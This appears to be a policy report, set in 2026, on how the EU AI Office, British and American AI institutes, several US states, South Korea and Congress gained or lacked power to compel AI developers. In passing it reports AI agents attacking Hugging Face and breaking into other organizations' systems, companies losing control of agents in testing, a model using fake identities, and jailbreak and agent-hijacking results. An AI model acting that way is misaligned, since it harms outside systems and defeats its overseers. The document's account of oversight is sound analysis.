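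Leaving out agencies that failed can also distort explanations of the delays. An agency must survive for 23 years to show a 23-year gap, so the longest delays come from weak agencies that firms and legislators tolerated. If governments tend to abolish weak agencies that annoy powerful firms, the surviving agencies will look friendly to industry even if no firm ever asked for a friendly regulator.

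## The EU AI Office, from founding in 2024 to its first formal requests in 2026

The EU AI Office opened almost two and a half years before it could compel AI developers to answer its questions. EU legislators set the starting date for that power in the AI Act in 2024 and kept to it. Britain's Digital Markets Unit also opened before it had powers, but nobody knew when it would get them.

The European Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, though the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office* dates its formation to 21 February. Under the AI Act, the Office is a function of the Commission, and any reference to it counts as a reference to the Commission. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the Office therefore has no members of its own, and its orders and fines are legally the Commission's. The table shows the timetable as it stood when the AI Act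 became law.

| Date | What was due to start | Time since February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 5 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices | Almost 1 year |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 1 year 5 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to investigate, correct and fine those providers, and most rules for high-risk systems | 2 years 5 months |
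| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models on the market before August 2025, and rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 3 years 5 months |

The Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026 for newer models but only from August 2027 for older ones, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay applies to few of the models that were leading in August 2026, because developers replace their best models so often that most were no more than a year old. It matters more for copyright holders because, according to the business news site PYMNTS, providers of the older models have until 2027 to publish a summary of their training data.

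### A year of duties without enforcement

Since 2 August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI acting outside human control, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. This matters because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

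The Commission gave companies guidelines for working out whether they had these duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ basic arithmetic operations to train. The Commission also supplied a template for the training-data summary.

The Commission published more detailed guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025, only weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way.

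Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. The Commission promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information. That promise meant little until August 2026, because the Commission could not send requests backed by penalties before then.

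The Office spent the year in what Christoph calls a collaborative mode (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, also remembers its supervision as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In January 2026, several large developers were still slow to disclose their training data, although open-source providers such as Hugging Face had already published detailed summaries, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary the law already required, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active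 on compliance*).

The Office had even less leverage when it wanted to examine a model itself. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about AI and cybersecurity. The Commission held four or five meetings with the company without obtaining access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI did offer the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering. Persuasion eventually had some effect, and by June Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the company had decided when to make the offer and which agency would receive it.

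### The powers that began in August 2026

The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By contrast, national authorities in 27 countries share enforcement of EU privacy law, and Christoph thinks this has slowed it. The Office's powers over model providers get more intrusive as a case goes on.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission send providers requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines. It can ask for technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is meeting its duties.

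If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself. It can also do so after a warning about serious risks from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot watch what the testers do.

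The AI Office can run its own experiments on a provider's AI models. This goes further than the nearest older equivalent, the 1906 law that let the railroad commission's examiners inspect a company's books at any time. The Office can also appoint outside experts to run the experiments, after checking for recent contracts and other ties with the provider. That check may be awkward, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that make them.

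Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk or, in the worst cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a violation.

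A provider can obey a withdrawal order fairly easily when the model runs on its own servers. If the provider has released the weights for anyone to download, it can stop distributing them but can't get the existing copies back.

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million for companies with worldwide turnover below €500 million, and at 3% of turnover for larger ones. Christoph puts the maximum for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion.

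Lawyers disagree about the maximum fine for withholding information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq says a model provider that ignores a request faces the full 3% or €15 million. Mondaq appears to be right, because the lower figure comes from Article 99, which covers false information about AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. If so, a provider can't reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence.

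The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings, and the reply can be no longer than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. If a violation continues, the five years don't begin until it stops, so they haven't begun for a company that should have published its training-data summary in August 2025 and still hasn't done so.

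According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission adopted the procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern took effect. The delay probably had no practical effect, since the rules concern model tests and fines, and the Commission started by asking questions.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

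EU regulators often have two ways to ask a company for information. The company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers falsely. If the regulator adopts a decision requiring the information, the company has to answer, though it can challenge the decision in court.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, applies this distinction to AI systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the same company that made the underlying model. If that company defies a decision, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

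The position is less clear for the models themselves, because these rules on simple requests don't cover requests under Article 91. Mondaq calls Article 91 requests legally binding. Yet the Commission titled its first ones "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and a Commission spokesman also called them simple requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Companies are legally obliged to answer, but if one ignores the first letter, the Commission sends another before it considers a fine. A provider that ignored the first letter would therefore probably have escaped an immediate penalty.

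Under the procedural rules, the Commission must adopt a decision to get access to a model, and the decision must specify the technical means and the time limit. Testing a model therefore requires a more formal process than requesting information about it.

### The incidents of July 2026

In the last weeks before the AI Office's powers took effect, AI models under test reached systems outside the companies testing them. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations' systems.

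Both companies disclosed these incidents before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August. Legislators had chosen that date two years earlier, so the powers were not a response to the incidents, whereas insider trading scandals had helped to bring about the American securities commission's power to impose fines. Providers of advanced models already had a duty to address cyberattacks and loss of control, and OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act. But for the rest of July, the Commission could not have forced either company to disclose more than it wanted to.

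The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence. If the July incidents had happened in September 2025, the Commission would have waited most of a year before it could demand documents. It can now ask about them, but it would probably struggle to fine anyone, because the article on fines did not yet apply in July.

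### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August 2026, most likely on Monday the 24th, 22 days after the powers began. Mätzler says the Office sent its first information requests that day, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because on Wednesday 26 August Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. The same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend, since the 29th was a Saturday.

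Virkkunen described two sets of questions. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second set concerned copyright and training data. Its recipients had either not published the required summary or not answered the Office's informal questions.

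Euractiv and Mondaq report that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, but Commission statements suggest a lower number. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that more than 30 companies had received requests about copyright and safety combined, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

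The Commission at first refused to name any recipient. Regnier said that these were simple requests and that talks with all the companies were continuing. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

Christoph had suggested in May that the Office could either send requests to every company that signed the code, which would have made such letters routine, or wait until something went wrong. The Office took a middle course, writing to many companies at once within weeks of the July incidents. It left out some providers because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. A company that talked during the unenforced year could avoid a formal letter, a modest reward for cooperating. But a misleading informal answer doesn't carry the same risk of a fine.

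The Commission's tone hardened in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In October Virkkunen said fierce competition might lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. She also said a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

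By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a model evaluation or formal proceedings against any model provider. Four months is too short to conclude much from this. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects the same pattern for AI, with more corrective orders than large fines at first. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

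Some campaigners would like the Commission to move faster. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking her to use the powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a disaster.

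The AI Office also faces pressure not to fine companies. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies that the AI Office would fine first are also American.

### Staff and testing capacity

The Office had about 60 staff in 2024 and 145 by July 2026. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of the 145 worked on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Touzet estimates that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement. If the whole safety team studied only the ten or so companies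 that received the safety questions, each company would get about four people.

The Commission has asked for another 38 staff to monitor AI companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was adding them, but a day earlier Soares had described them as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office therefore probably began enforcement with its existing staff. Pour Demain, a policy group that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

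The July amendments require the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still has to come through the normal budget. They also increased the Office's workload, because it now supervises many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

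Testing is probably the AI Office's weakest area. In September the Commission said it was still working on secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself. It has sought outside contractors for safety testing, including tests of AI agents, and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Virkkunen has said that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them well takes expertise and time. The Commission has therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models, along with its questions. For now it seems to depend heavily on tests the companies arrange.

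The Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a complaint channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. These could be valuable, since an engineer may know about a problem that the Commission wouldn't think to ask about.

### The postponed high-risk rules

Legislators delayed part of the timetable. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a machine's safety functions. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's powers over models began, but the July amendments postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

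The amending law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Its preamble attributes the amendment to delays in the technical standards that would specify how companies can comply and in the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems.

The change delayed the high-risk rules but not the Commission's powers over model providers, perhaps because those powers depended mostly on the Commission's own preparations, while the high-risk rules also depended on standards bodies and 27 national governments. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, complaining of unclear and overlapping regulation. The Commission rejected a general pause at the time (Agence Europe's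 *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

The same amendments also added a ban to the AI Act, effective since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Whether the scheduled delay helped

The best argument for delaying enforcement by a year is that neither the providers nor the Commission were ready in August 2025. The code of practice had been out for only a few weeks, and a company could hardly have rebuilt its safety procedures around it in that time. Mätzler writes that providers could use the year to work out which rules applied to them, draft their documents, appoint a representative and sign the code. The Commission used it to hire staff and write its procedures. Once enforcement began, the Commission sent its first requests within three weeks, and it already knew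 which companies had not published their summaries.

Critics can point to the largest companies, which had the most money for compliance but which the Office found more hesitant than some smaller ones. About 20 companies still owed the Commission answers about copyright or training data a year after those duties began, though some may have until 2027 to comply if all their models are old enough. During the same year, the Commission failed to get access to a model that worried it, and two leading developers lost control of models in testing.

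A year of enforcement might not have prevented the July incidents. The Commission had no test environment of its own, and it would have had to ask the right questions in time. But it would have been able to ask about security and testing before the incidents, and to fine a company that ignored it.

The two arguments are about different powers. Companies needed time to prepare before facing fines for failing to meet new and complicated duties, but much less time before having to answer questions truthfully. The Act delayed both powers until the same day. Legislators could have let the Commission demand information from August 2025, with fines only for refusing or lying, and still given companies until August 2026 to meet the other duties. The Office would have had fewer staff to read the answers, but it would not have had to rely on the largest developers to volunteer them.

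## AI institutes and regulators that cannot yet compel firms

Britain and the United States each created a government institute to test advanced AI models a few months before the EU AI Office was set up. The EU has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. The British and American institutes still have no legal power over the companies whose models they test, and a company can stop cooperating at any time. Several American states and South Korea have passed AI laws with penalties, though some of those penalties have not yet taken effect.

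### Two institutes without a statute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute, part of the science and technology ministry. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That year it had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies, and a budget of about £66 million.

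The American institute dates from the same week in November 2023. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency of the Commerce Department, and its first job was to help carry out President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. No statute had created the institute, so he could rename it without a vote in Congress.

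CAISI also has much less money than its British counterpart. Congress appropriates $15 million for it, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If an AI expert costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing.

Both institutes can publish research, write guidance on testing, and ask companies for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute works through similar agreements. It has said since its launch that it is not a regulator, and it refuses to certify any model as safe.

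Neither institute can demand a document, delay a release or order a company to fix a flaw. By contrast, the Moving Commission, the hypothetical agency that needed Hartley's invoices, could ask a judge for them. If a company declines to take part, the institutes' testers can still use the public version of its model. They can also complain publicly, though this could reduce their future access.

The British Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Parliament had apparently not passed such a law by early December 2026, three years and a month after the institute's founding. The Digital Markets Unit, which also started without powers, had its statute within the same length of time.

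US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law in June 2026 that would formally establish CAISI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The draft would also authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay experts above the normal federal scale. The sponsors later split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

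CAISI can't claim the missing powers for itself. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that American courts would require a new act of Congress before any agency could restrict the release of AI models.

### What the institutes have found

In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, which EU officials were trying to get access to that spring. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

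The institute also tests the safeguards that companies put on their models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, although some systems took far more effort. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

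Companies sometimes act on such findings quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take control of the systems it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, about as fast as a legal order could have achieved. But the repair was cheap and protected OpenAI's customers, so the company had its own reasons to make it. It is less certain that a company would act voluntarily if the remedy delayed it by months while its competitors released new models.

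The best-known evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had no agreement with DeepSeek but didn't need its permission, because anyone could download the models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an institute that answers to a minister who promotes American technology may find it harder to publish equally bad results about an American company.

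### Access on the companies' terms

The leading developers accepted at the Bletchley summit that governments should help test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that, of four major developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access.

Google released a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterward, according to Time. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The institute had no legal power to settle the disagreement, as a regulator could have, or even to require Google to explain the delay.

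President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept American AI testing voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to design a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

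The administration has since put more pressure on developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House task force on superintelligence gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also think a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, informal pressure may get the government more access than CAISI's agreements do on their own. But the pressure lasts only as long as the president wants it to, and it gives a company no clear decision to challenge in court.

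### California sues without using its new law

California passed the first US law regulating developers of the most advanced AI models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

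*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Because the companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and state officials check their claims. Legislators also wanted evidence on which to base stronger rules later.

Checking those claims takes skilled staff. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

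The penalties have been available since the law took effect, but Bonta had apparently not sought one by early December 2026. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under older laws over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for creating a public nuisance.

The definition of a critical safety incident may help explain his choice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the California and New York laws, an incident must generally involve actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, and it began in a test that prompted the models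 to look for weaknesses to exploit. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the reporting duty didn't apply.

Bonta also used his ordinary powers to obtain information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that his office sent OpenAI a subpoena in October. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a speed that federal agencies of the last century rarely matched, even with powers designed for the job.

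The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counts each of the 80 incidents as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counts a violation for each of a million customers who relied on a misleading statement about safety, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

A court order may matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)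 notes that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot." No court has ruled on the claims, and OpenAI could appeal if it loses.

Older laws let Bonta sue quickly after an attack, but they don't give his office a right to test a model before release. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* summarizes the much stronger powers that Newsom has proposed. Under these proposals, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, put major developers under continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and cap the computing power they devote to AI that does AI research. These are recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December 2026.

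### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and publish an annual report. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

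New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, so companies and officials had a year to prepare. The EU instead imposed duties a year before it could fine companies for breaching them. New York's approach is easier to defend in theory, because it leaves no period when companies can ignore duties that officials cannot enforce, but the state could require nothing from developers in 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

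South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it was promulgated, and the science ministry enforces it. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label certain AI-generated content. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The Act also gives South Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, a statutory basis that the British and American institutes lack, but the institute still mainly does research and testing.

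The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop them. But it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to investigate only in exceptional cases during that time, such as those involving deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which might worry a small firm but would be negligible for a large developer. Even after the grace period ends, the ministry will have to rely mostly on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

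| | Law takes effect | Fines possible from | Maximum fine | First fine, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Apparently none |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet possible |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | About $20,000 | None during the grace period |

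### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three broad proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It places heavier duties on developers that spend more on AI. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess the companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's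 AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties in the areas it covered. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that lets states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

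A regulator under the FRONTIER Act would have few usable powers on its first day. Under secretaries normally need Senate confirmation, the step that stalled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2011. Once in office, the under secretary would have to license assessors before they could examine any company. The bill also contains no binding federal safety standards, so an assessor's bad report might not lead to an order unless the danger was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before danger is imminent.

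Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. As with the FRONTIER Act, independent organizations would do the testing, so approvals can't work properly until those organizations are ready.

A licensing law also has to settle what happens if the government is late in reviewing a model. A shortage of examiners could delay a harmless model for months if the company must wait for an answer, or let a dangerous one through if it doesn't have to wait. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, sponsored by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that the company could release the model if the government missed the deadline. That protects companies from a slow regulator,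 but it makes the bill's main safeguard depend on how many reviewers the agency can hire.

The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Under the bill, CAISI could require limits on how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and continued human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three proposals.

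They also call the SAFE AI Act's timetable its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the president signed the act. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to judge whether that was necessary, and would probably have to rely on voluntary tests, news reports and the company's own account.

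| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, revised by one sponsor in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Licensed independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| How the government could stop a model | Suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Refusing approval | Emergency halt, later also blocking release |
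| What would have to wait | Assessments, until the regulator licenses assessors | Full reviews, until testing organizations are ready | Most measures, for 18 months |

Some delay is reasonable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards, and federal rulemaking is slow because agencies must publish proposals and answer objections. Mark and Scher warn that this procedure may be too slow for AI. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thinks AI could be doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027, and that rules must therefore be in place within nine months at most. His forecast may be wrong, but if he is right, the emergency power is the only main measure in the SAFE AI Act that would take effect in time.

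Congress could move faster on a narrower law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it.

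None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

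### Whether the institutes bring binding powers closer

Supporters of the institutes argue that a later regulator will need people who already know how to test advanced models. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could perhaps test models faster and more independently itself than by creating a market of private assessors. Gottheimer also doubts that private testers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

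Critics worry that testing by agreement looks enough like oversight to reduce the pressure for real oversight. A company can tell legislators that government experts have already examined its model, without mentioning that they had no power to stop its release. Richard Olney used the same reasoning in 1892 when he advised leaving the weak railroad commission alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that ministers should back the government institute's testing with powers to block unsafe models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a related point about private auditors, who she says "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

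Recent events in the United States mostly support the first view. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI new powers, and the June draft would have increased its budget more than sixfold. Legislators seem to treat the center as something to build on, but its work did not create the momentum. In early September, Irwin complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that politicians were busy with other matters, even after the Hugging Face attack and a British institute's report of an Anthropic model using "multiple fake identities." Most of the stronger proposals came later, after more incidents and an election.

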